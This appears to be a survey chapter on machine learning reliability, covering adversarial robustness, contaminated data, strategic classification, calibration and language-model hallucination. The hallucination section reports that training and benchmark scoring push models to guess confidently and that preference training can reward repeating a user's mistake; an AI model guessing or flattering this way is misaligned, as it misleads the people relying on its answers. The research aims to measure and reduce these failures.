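An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers define "slightly" by fixing a set of permitted changes, S. For images, S often allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a model takes the 3,072 colour values of a small image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the total will raise it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by 0.017. The deliberate changes have 55 times the effect, so good results on noisy photographs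 are weak evidence of resistance to attack.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, L is the loss and δ is the change to input x. The attacker solves the inner maximum by choosing δ to raise the loss, and the developer solves the outer minimum by choosing θ to lower it. Adversarial training solves both problems approximately. For each training image, the algorithm changes the image in several small steps that raise the loss, moving δ back into the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. It then trains the model on the altered image.

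The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every model, and the attacks can change each colour value by at most 8 steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds first place with a large network trained on 300 million synthetic images.

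| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. One entry scored 75.3% on the standard set of attacks, which would have put it first, but another attack lowered its score to 73.1%. Four published defences on the same list score below 2%.

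### What a certificate proves

A certified guarantee proves that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such proofs for ImageNet classifiers. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. A small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much.

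If the winning answer has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ, no change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can overturn it. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared colour changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the limit is 0.5. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers against changes up to that length on 49% of ImageNet images. A change of length 0.5 could move one colour value halfway across its range, or every value in a typical image by a third of a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

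The certificate is slow to compute because each answer requires many runs of the model. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies this slowness as the method's main weakness. Other kinds of proof can reduce accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench gets only 44.7% of unaltered images right. Its proven accuracy under attack is 32.2%, almost equal to the 32.6% it scores against real attacks.

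### Changes outside the permitted set

Adversarial training and certificates both apply to the set S that the developer chose. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image models against bounded colour changes, then tested them against six other attacks, including artificial fog, snow and warping. For each attack, a score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained against that attack.

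| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of the trained kind | Six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Changes of up to 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Changes of up to 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both defended models beat the ordinary one on everything except unaltered images, so some of the protection carried over to the other attacks. But training against larger changes improved resistance to the attack used in training and reduced resistance to the others. The min-max objective does not penalize a network for relying on features that fog would hide but small colour changes leave intact.

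Results on natural shifts are mixed. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), adversarially trained models did 5 to 7 points better than expected on two sets of video frames. However, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found that models with the same architecture show a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with natural shifts. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on several domains still resist attacks on images from a new one. Resistance to attacks can therefore carry over to new images more readily than to other kinds of change.

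*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training against many attacks at once, along with new objectives, larger models and ensembles, and finds that the gains in robustness remain limited.

With language models, it is hard even to define the set of permitted inputs. An altered image has to look the same to a person, but someone trying to get a chatbot past its safety rules can write anything. Without limits on the text, a proof has no defined set of inputs to cover, so developers depend heavily on trying attacks and fixing the weaknesses they find. Bartoldson and colleagues point to researchers who doubt that fully protecting such large models is practical, given how much computing protecting even CIFAR-10 models takes.

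### False training data

Statisticians have studied corrupted data since the 1960s, when, as *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) recounts, John Tukey and Peter Huber introduced models of contamination. In Huber's version, the data come from the mixture

(1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

where P is the distribution of interest, ε is the share of false data, and Q can be anything. In a harsher version, an adversary inspects the sample first and then replaces a share ε of it.

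Suppose nine loan applicants have monthly incomes of $2,000, $2,200, $2,400 and so on up to $3,600. The mean and the median are both $2,800. If someone changes the lowest income to $360,000, the mean jumps to $42,578, while the median rises only to $3,000. A larger false value would raise the mean further but leave the median at $3,000. Even with four false values, the median stays within the range of the honest incomes, but someone who falsifies five can set it to any value.

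This protection weakens when each record has many measurements. Suppose every record has 10,000 measurements, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the records are false. Taking the median of each measurement separately gives an error of up to 0.013 in each, but across all 10,000 these errors can combine to a distance of 0.013 × √10,000, or 1.3.

Discarding records far from the centre doesn't help much. If each record has 10,000 measurements with variance 1, honest records also lie about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. An adversary who controls 1% of the records can place them all at that distance in the same direction, which shifts the mean by 1. This also raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) used this kind of change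 to develop some of the first efficient algorithms whose error doesn't grow with the number of measurements. One of them finds the direction with the most variance, removes the outliers along it, and repeats until no direction has unusually high variance.

The guarantee depends on what the statistician knows about the honest data. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives the best possible rates. If the honest data have a variance of 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the distance between the estimated and true means is of order ε√log(1/ε). If the variance is only known to be at most 1 in every direction, the distance is of order √ε. When 1% of the data are false (ε = 0.01), the distances are about 0.02 and 0.1, up to a constant factor, regardless of how many measurements each record has.

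Collecting more data doesn't shrink this error as it does ordinary sampling error, because the number of false records grows in proportion to the sample. Early algorithms also assume a sample size of order d/ε², where d is the number of measurements, as *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) explains. For the example above, that is about 100 million records. With far fewer, even the average of the honest records is off by more than ε.

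### Applicants who know the cutoff

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who change their own data to get a better decision. In its opening example, a school notices that pupils with many books at home do well. If the school uses the number of books in admissions, parents can fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chances.

"Strategic Classification" models the interaction between an institution and the people it classifies as a two-move game. The institution publishes a classifier f. Each person with features x then switches to the features x′ that maximize the value of the decision f(x′) minus the cost of changing from x to x′. The institution wants its decisions to be right about people's original features, so it has to choose f with their response in mind.

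Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600, because people who start at 600 or above repay and the others don't. Each extra point costs an applicant $10, and a loan is worth $500 to each applicant. Anyone up to 50 points short of the cutoff will pay for the missing points, assuming that people who would only break even do so too. An applicant who starts at 570 spends $300 and gets the loan. The bank ends up lending to everyone who started at 550 or above.

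If the bank raises the cutoff to 650, an applicant who starts at 599 would have to spend $510 and gives up, while one who starts at 600 spends $500 and gets the loan. The bank's decisions are right again, but applicants who start between 600 and 649, who were already qualified, now spend an average of $255 each to get the loan, if their scores are evenly spread. Those who start at 650 or above spend nothing.

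The correction works because the bank knows the cost and it is the same for everyone, a typical assumption in this research, as in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025). If points cost some people $5 and others $20, no single cutoff restores the right decisions. With a cutoff of 650, someone who starts at 590 and pays $5 a point gets a loan by spending $300, while someone who starts at 610 and pays $20 a point would need to spend $800 and doesn't get one. The model also treats every change as gaming, but an applicant who gains points by paying off debts may have become a better risk.

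Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for "separable" costs. A separable cost is an amount that depends on the new features minus an amount that depends on the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable in the worst case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other must be free in at least one direction. That condition is reasonable for a single score, which anyone can lower at no cost, but not for a mixture of income, age and debts. Still, Hardt and colleagues' method tolerated errors in the assumed costs in an experiment on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

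### Models that change their own data

Predictions can also change outcomes without any gaming. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results when an institution uses a model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself:

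θ* minimizes E[L(θ, Z)] over θ, where Z is drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model back.

Suppose borrowers default at a rate of 10% plus a fifth of the rate the bank predicts. A bank that starts by predicting 10% observes 12%. It retrains, predicts 12% and observes 12.4%. After the next retraining it observes 12.48%, and with further retraining it settles at 12.5%, the stable prediction.

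Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always reaches a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least γ, and its slope must change no faster than β. In the default example, with squared error as the loss, ε is 0.2 and γ/β is 1, so the condition holds. If any condition fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

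A traffic forecast can fail in this way. If an app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it predicts a clear road, they all take it and cause a jam. Retraining alternates between the two predictions forever, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt changes in behavior are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction passes a threshold.

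A stable model can also be a poor one. Suppose the bank with the credit scores ignores gaming, starts with a cutoff of 600, and after each round picks the cutoff that would have made the fewest errors on its latest data. The same number of applicants start at every score. In the first round, everyone who started between 550 and 600 shows a score of exactly 600, and nearly all of them default, so the bank raises the cutoff to 601. Applicants adjust their scores to match, and the cutoff rises by one point each round until it reaches 625. The people who show 625 started between 575 and 625, and a bare majority of them repay, so the bank stays at 625. It still wrongly lends to everyone who started between 575 and 599. A cutoff of 650 is also stable and makes no errors, but retraining never reaches it.

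### The case for a joint subject

The organizers of the 2025 NeurIPS workshop on unreliable data treated these problems together with distribution shift, and the mathematics supports that choice. Adversarial training is a form of distributionally robust optimization, the worst-case method that *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents as a remedy for shift. It optimizes for the worst of the distributions that an attacker can produce through permitted changes. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, in which the model itself causes the shift.

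Results on one topic have also been extended to the others. One of the workshop's talks, *Learning reliably under adversarial attacks, distribution shifts and strategic agents*, described guarantees first developed for corrupted training data and later extended to altered inputs, distribution shifts and strategic users. The topics also overlap in practice. A bank that sees more defaults may not know whether applicants are gaming its score or the economy has worsened, and retraining is a common response to both.

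The remedies can conflict, however. Methods for neglected groups give more weight to cases that the model gets wrong, while methods for corrupted data remove cases that don't fit. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training images, so a filter set to remove 1% of the data as false could discard the images most needed for training. Studying the problems together reveals this conflict, but the data alone may not show which remedy is right.

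### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The main objection to worst-case methods is that they make models less accurate on ordinary inputs for all users, most of whom never face an attacker. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Among models with similar architectures, the adversarially trained ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the benchmark.

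On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate, and the defended model from Bartoldson and colleagues is 93.7% accurate. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the defended one makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. The share of altered images reaching a wildlife camera is likely to be far lower. But the calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious and that the share of attacks is fixed. A forged cheque costs more than a misread one, and forgers will send more of them once they learn that the software always accepts them.

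The tests may also be too harsh. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from this small study that people would label only about 90% of the attacked test set correctly. Some of the attacks had made the original label wrong. For example, a picture labeled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. They projected that model accuracy would also level off near 90% with larger models and datasets, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

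Strategic classification avoids some of this pessimism by taking costs into account. The bank's cutoff would be useless against an opponent who could change any score for free, but at $10 a point nobody changes their score by more than 50 points. Robust statistics can be useful even without an opponent. Incomes and insurance claims often have heavy tails, meaning that a few genuine values are enormous and distort the mean much as false ones do. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* cites a 2025 proof by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and Daniel Lee that a mean estimator that is optimal against adversarial contamination is also optimal for heavy-tailed data.

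## Overconfidence and calibration

A model's errors on adversarially altered images or on slides from a new hospital do less damage if its confidence falls when errors become likely. A pathologist, for example, can then use low confidence to identify which slides to check again.

### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer being right. The model is calibrated if, at every level p,

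P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p

It is overconfident if its answers are right less often than that, and underconfident if they are right more often.

A test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so testers sort the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

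ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right. It is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second, each by 20 points, so with one bin per group its ECE is 0.20. If all 200 answers go in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and the ECE is zero. ECE figures from studies that use different bins are therefore only roughly comparable.

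### Calibrated but useless

If it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. They lack discrimination, because they don't give higher probabilities to the days when it rains. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier can get a perfect ECE in the same way, by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input.

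The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table covers 100 days, with rain on 24 of the 40 cloudy days and 6 of the 60 clear ones.

| Forecaster | Cloudy days | Clear days | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
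| Constant | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.210 |
| Careful | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.150 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.186 |

ECE puts the overconfident forecaster last, although anyone who knew of his habit could read his 90% as 60% and do as well as with the careful one. No such correction can rescue the constant forecast. The Brier score puts the three in a more sensible order, because it combines three quantities:

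Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is how unpredictable rain is overall, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution measures discrimination and is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06 for the careful and overconfident forecasters and zero for the constant one. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency. It is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.036 for the overconfident forecaster and zero for the other two.

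Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Another is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two scores differ most on rare events. If an accident has a probability of one in 1,000, forecasting zero instead raises the expected Brier score by only one millionth, but the log loss is infinite if the accident happens.

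### How image classifiers became overconfident

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that this was no longer true, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The larger network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.165, against 0.049 for the old one.

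Guo and colleagues' explanation for overconfidence starts with log loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimize. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence. It then gives answers on new images with the same high confidence, including the wrong ones. Late in one CIFAR-100 run, log loss on the test images rose even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors cause poor calibration.

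The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides the trained classifier's raw score z_k for each category k by a constant T:

probability of category k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top category gets a probability of 87% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. Choosing T this way reduced the large network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method, which fits thousands of numbers instead of one, overfitted the held-out examples and raised the ECE to 0.255.

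A single temperature works well only if the model is overconfident to a similar degree across its predictions. The temperature that corrects the overconfident forecaster's 90% to 60% would also change his 10% forecasts, which were already correct, to 40%. The method also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model is used on.

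### Why calibration fails under shift

Calibration depends on the distribution as well as the model. If the transcription service assigns 95% confidence to every request, it is perfectly calibrated on its original mix of quiet rooms and cars. Once half of the requests come from cars, its accuracy falls to 79% and it is overconfident by 16 points. It would stay calibrated if its confidence matched its accuracy in each setting, 99% in quiet rooms and 59% in cars.

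Even that model could fail under a different shift. A model trained at the specialist clinic, where 67% of patients with a positive test are ill, would still predict a 67% chance of illness after a positive test in the general population, where the figure is 15%. An individual test result contains no evidence that the population has changed.

Ovadia and colleagues, from Google and DeepMind, measured how far confidence departs from accuracy as distribution shift gets worse. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on altered ones, using 16 kinds of alteration, such as blur, at five levels of intensity, for a total of 80 altered versions of each test set. They compared several methods, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the answers over many runs. The table shows the median and 75th percentile of the expected calibration error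 (ECE) across the altered versions.

| Method | ImageNet, middle | ImageNet, worst quarter | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Every method got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling still helped on altered photographs, but much less than on unaltered ones. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the researchers replaced some of the recorded values with random ones, scaling with a temperature chosen on the original data made the model's confidence less accurate, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

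Ensembles did best overall. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs, so the average stays high, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers it. If two networks give "cat" a probability of 95% and a third gives it 5%, the average is 65%. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated, so the gain does not come merely from more computing capacity. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit, though they need five times the computing and storage of one.

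An ensemble relies on disagreement between its networks, which shared training data can prevent. Networks trained on Waterbirds are likely to learn the same background shortcut, so an ensemble may be confidently wrong about a duck in a field. On the advertisements, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than a single network's. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained models on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of those classes and 60 unknown ones. Even with the best method, answers given at 90% confidence or higher were right less than 65% of the time.

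### Newer image models

By 2021 many researchers expected larger and more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models and found that the newest designs were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also declined more slowly as images became more corrupted. Within a family of models, larger versions were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated under distribution shift. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. For one network, the expected calibration error after temperature scaling was between 0.018 and 0.019 whether it had trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that network design mattered more.

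Minderer and colleagues also found that the models best calibrated on familiar images were the best calibrated under shift, whereas Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over. Ovadia and colleagues tried several ways of getting probabilities from much the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. Choosing a better-calibrated design may therefore help under shift even where correcting an existing model does not.

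In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three later designs were instead underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

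On ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set that lowered every model's accuracy, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three later designs and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Part of the fall for the later designs reflects initial underconfidence rather than robustness, because a shift lowers accuracy more than confidence and so moves an underconfident model towards correct calibration. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the effect of the shift. For a design called EVA, every correction the researchers tried made calibration worse under the two heaviest levels of corruption.

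Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned models on four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans. Convolutional networks, an older design, were consistently better calibrated on these images than transformers, regardless of the models' generation. A hospital therefore can't rely on ImageNet results to choose a well-calibrated model and has to measure calibration on its own images.

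### Getting a confidence from a language model

An image classifier produces a probability for each category, but a language model writes text, and testers can measure its confidence in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probability the model gives to each letter. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Finally, they can train the model, or a small classifier that uses its internal activity, to predict whether the model's answers will be right.

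Agreement between a model's repeated answers to a question is informative but can mislead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, and the disagreement was a sign of its uncertainty. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The correct answer is 1, so a model can be fairly consistent and still be wrong every time.

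Reinforcement learning can make a language model overconfident. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word by minimizing log loss, which is lowest when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. If A is the right answer to 60% of a certain kind of question, the model minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 60%. Developers then use reinforcement learning, often based on which answers people prefer, to make the model a better assistant. If the model earns a reward for each correct answer, its best policy is to answer A every time, so the probability of A rises towards 100% even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

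OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after later training. Human raters may have contributed to this loss of calibration. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can earn approval for repeating a user's mistake.

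Training on human preferences doesn't erase all information about uncertainty. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained this way were often better calibrated when they stated a percentage in words than when testers read their probabilities directly. Other studies have found stated percentages too high, so a developer still has to check them against the model's accuracy.

### Whether tests reward guessing

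Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer a two-part explanation of why language models state falsehoods so confidently. One part covers pretraining and the other covers what comes after it.

Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from its training data. A standard statistical method estimates how many such facts never appear in that data from the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. Their proof shows that, leaving out small corrections, a pretrained model's error rate when writing statements is at least twice its error rate when telling true statements from false ones. A model that cannot tell a person's real birthday from a wrong date judges wrongly half the time, so nearly all the birthdays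 it writes will be wrong.

Such a model could still learn to say "I don't know". The second part of the argument explains why it often doesn't:

1. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way.
2. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing pays whenever p is above zero.
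3. Developers train and select models to do well on these benchmarks.
4. Training therefore pushes models towards guessing, and a model that admits uncertainty ranks below an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. The model that declines to answer those 30 scores 70, and the model that guesses scores 73 on average.

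The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. With a penalty of 3, an answer has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is above zero only if p is above 75%. The guessing model now scores 73 − 27 × 3 = −8, while the cautious one still scores 70. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

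"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question's instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that models don't have to guess how cautious to be. One model can then be best at every confidence threshold by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. The paper recommends adding this rule to existing benchmarks because developers can ignore a new test devoted to hallucination.

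### Objections and replies

Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the true answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because "I don't know" also fails to match the true answer, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that avoids hallucination by declining some questions.

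OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that better models with web search will not make the problem disappear, because some real questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Search reduces the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but the scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in 2025 that people would abandon a chatbot that declined to answer 30% of their questions. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to prefer models that guess, regardless of what benchmarks reward. Stated confidence thresholds partly address this objection, because a company could set a low one for casual conversation and a high one for medical advice.

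The least certain premise is that benchmark scores are the reason models keep guessing. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nobody has shown experimentally that new scoring rules on public leaderboards would change how companies train their models. The incentive also doesn't explain every error. DeepSeek's V3 fails to count the letters in "DEEPSEEK" correctly, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to V3 being a weaker model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gets the count right by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues kept the main claim in the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

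A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model is less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right half the time, it will give them even when the penalty is 3.

### Rewarding calibrated answers

Developers can apply the same idea in training. TruthRL, a method Zhepei Wei and colleagues introduced in September 2025, gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining when the model's confidence is above 50%. The method reduced hallucinations compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

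Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence q along with its answer. Their reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, so the best q is the true probability p that the answer is right. With that q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first c, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and a model could get the maximum of zero by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question absent from training, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

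It is less clear what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The predictions tracked the models' true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for familiar subjects.

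On unfamiliar questions, a confidence estimate learned through training can show that a model's answers vary, but it is much less likely to reveal an error the model makes every time. Ensembles have the same weakness. Yax and colleagues conclude that calibration training may not teach models a general ability to detect their confident errors.

### Current models on tests that penalize errors

AA-Omniscience, a widely used test run by the company Artificial Analysis, already subtracts points for errors. It consists of difficult factual questions, and a model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declining to answer doesn't change the score, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

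Scores rose quickly in 2026. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5, then the most accurate model, at 20 earlier in the year and later listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with 67 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others.

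| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The newer models answer more questions correctly, and they guess less often when they can't. Still, when Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines to answer.

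Artificial Analysis calls the figure in the last column the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%. Its net score is no higher than 64, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%. It therefore answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but it makes very few errors. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 3 per error instead of 1, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher if its accuracy is above about 49%.

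The hallucination rate is a poor measure of calibration by itself. A model that was exactly 60% sure of every answer would score best by answering every question, and its hallucination rate would then be 100%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know. Testing calibration directly would require models to state their confidence in each answer, and AA-Omniscience scores don't use stated confidence.

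## Abstention and guaranteed error rates

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing a case to a person, when an error is too likely. The simplest rule is to answer if the model's confidence is at least some threshold τ and to decline otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

coverage = P(confidence ≥ τ)

selective risk = P(wrong | confidence ≥ τ)

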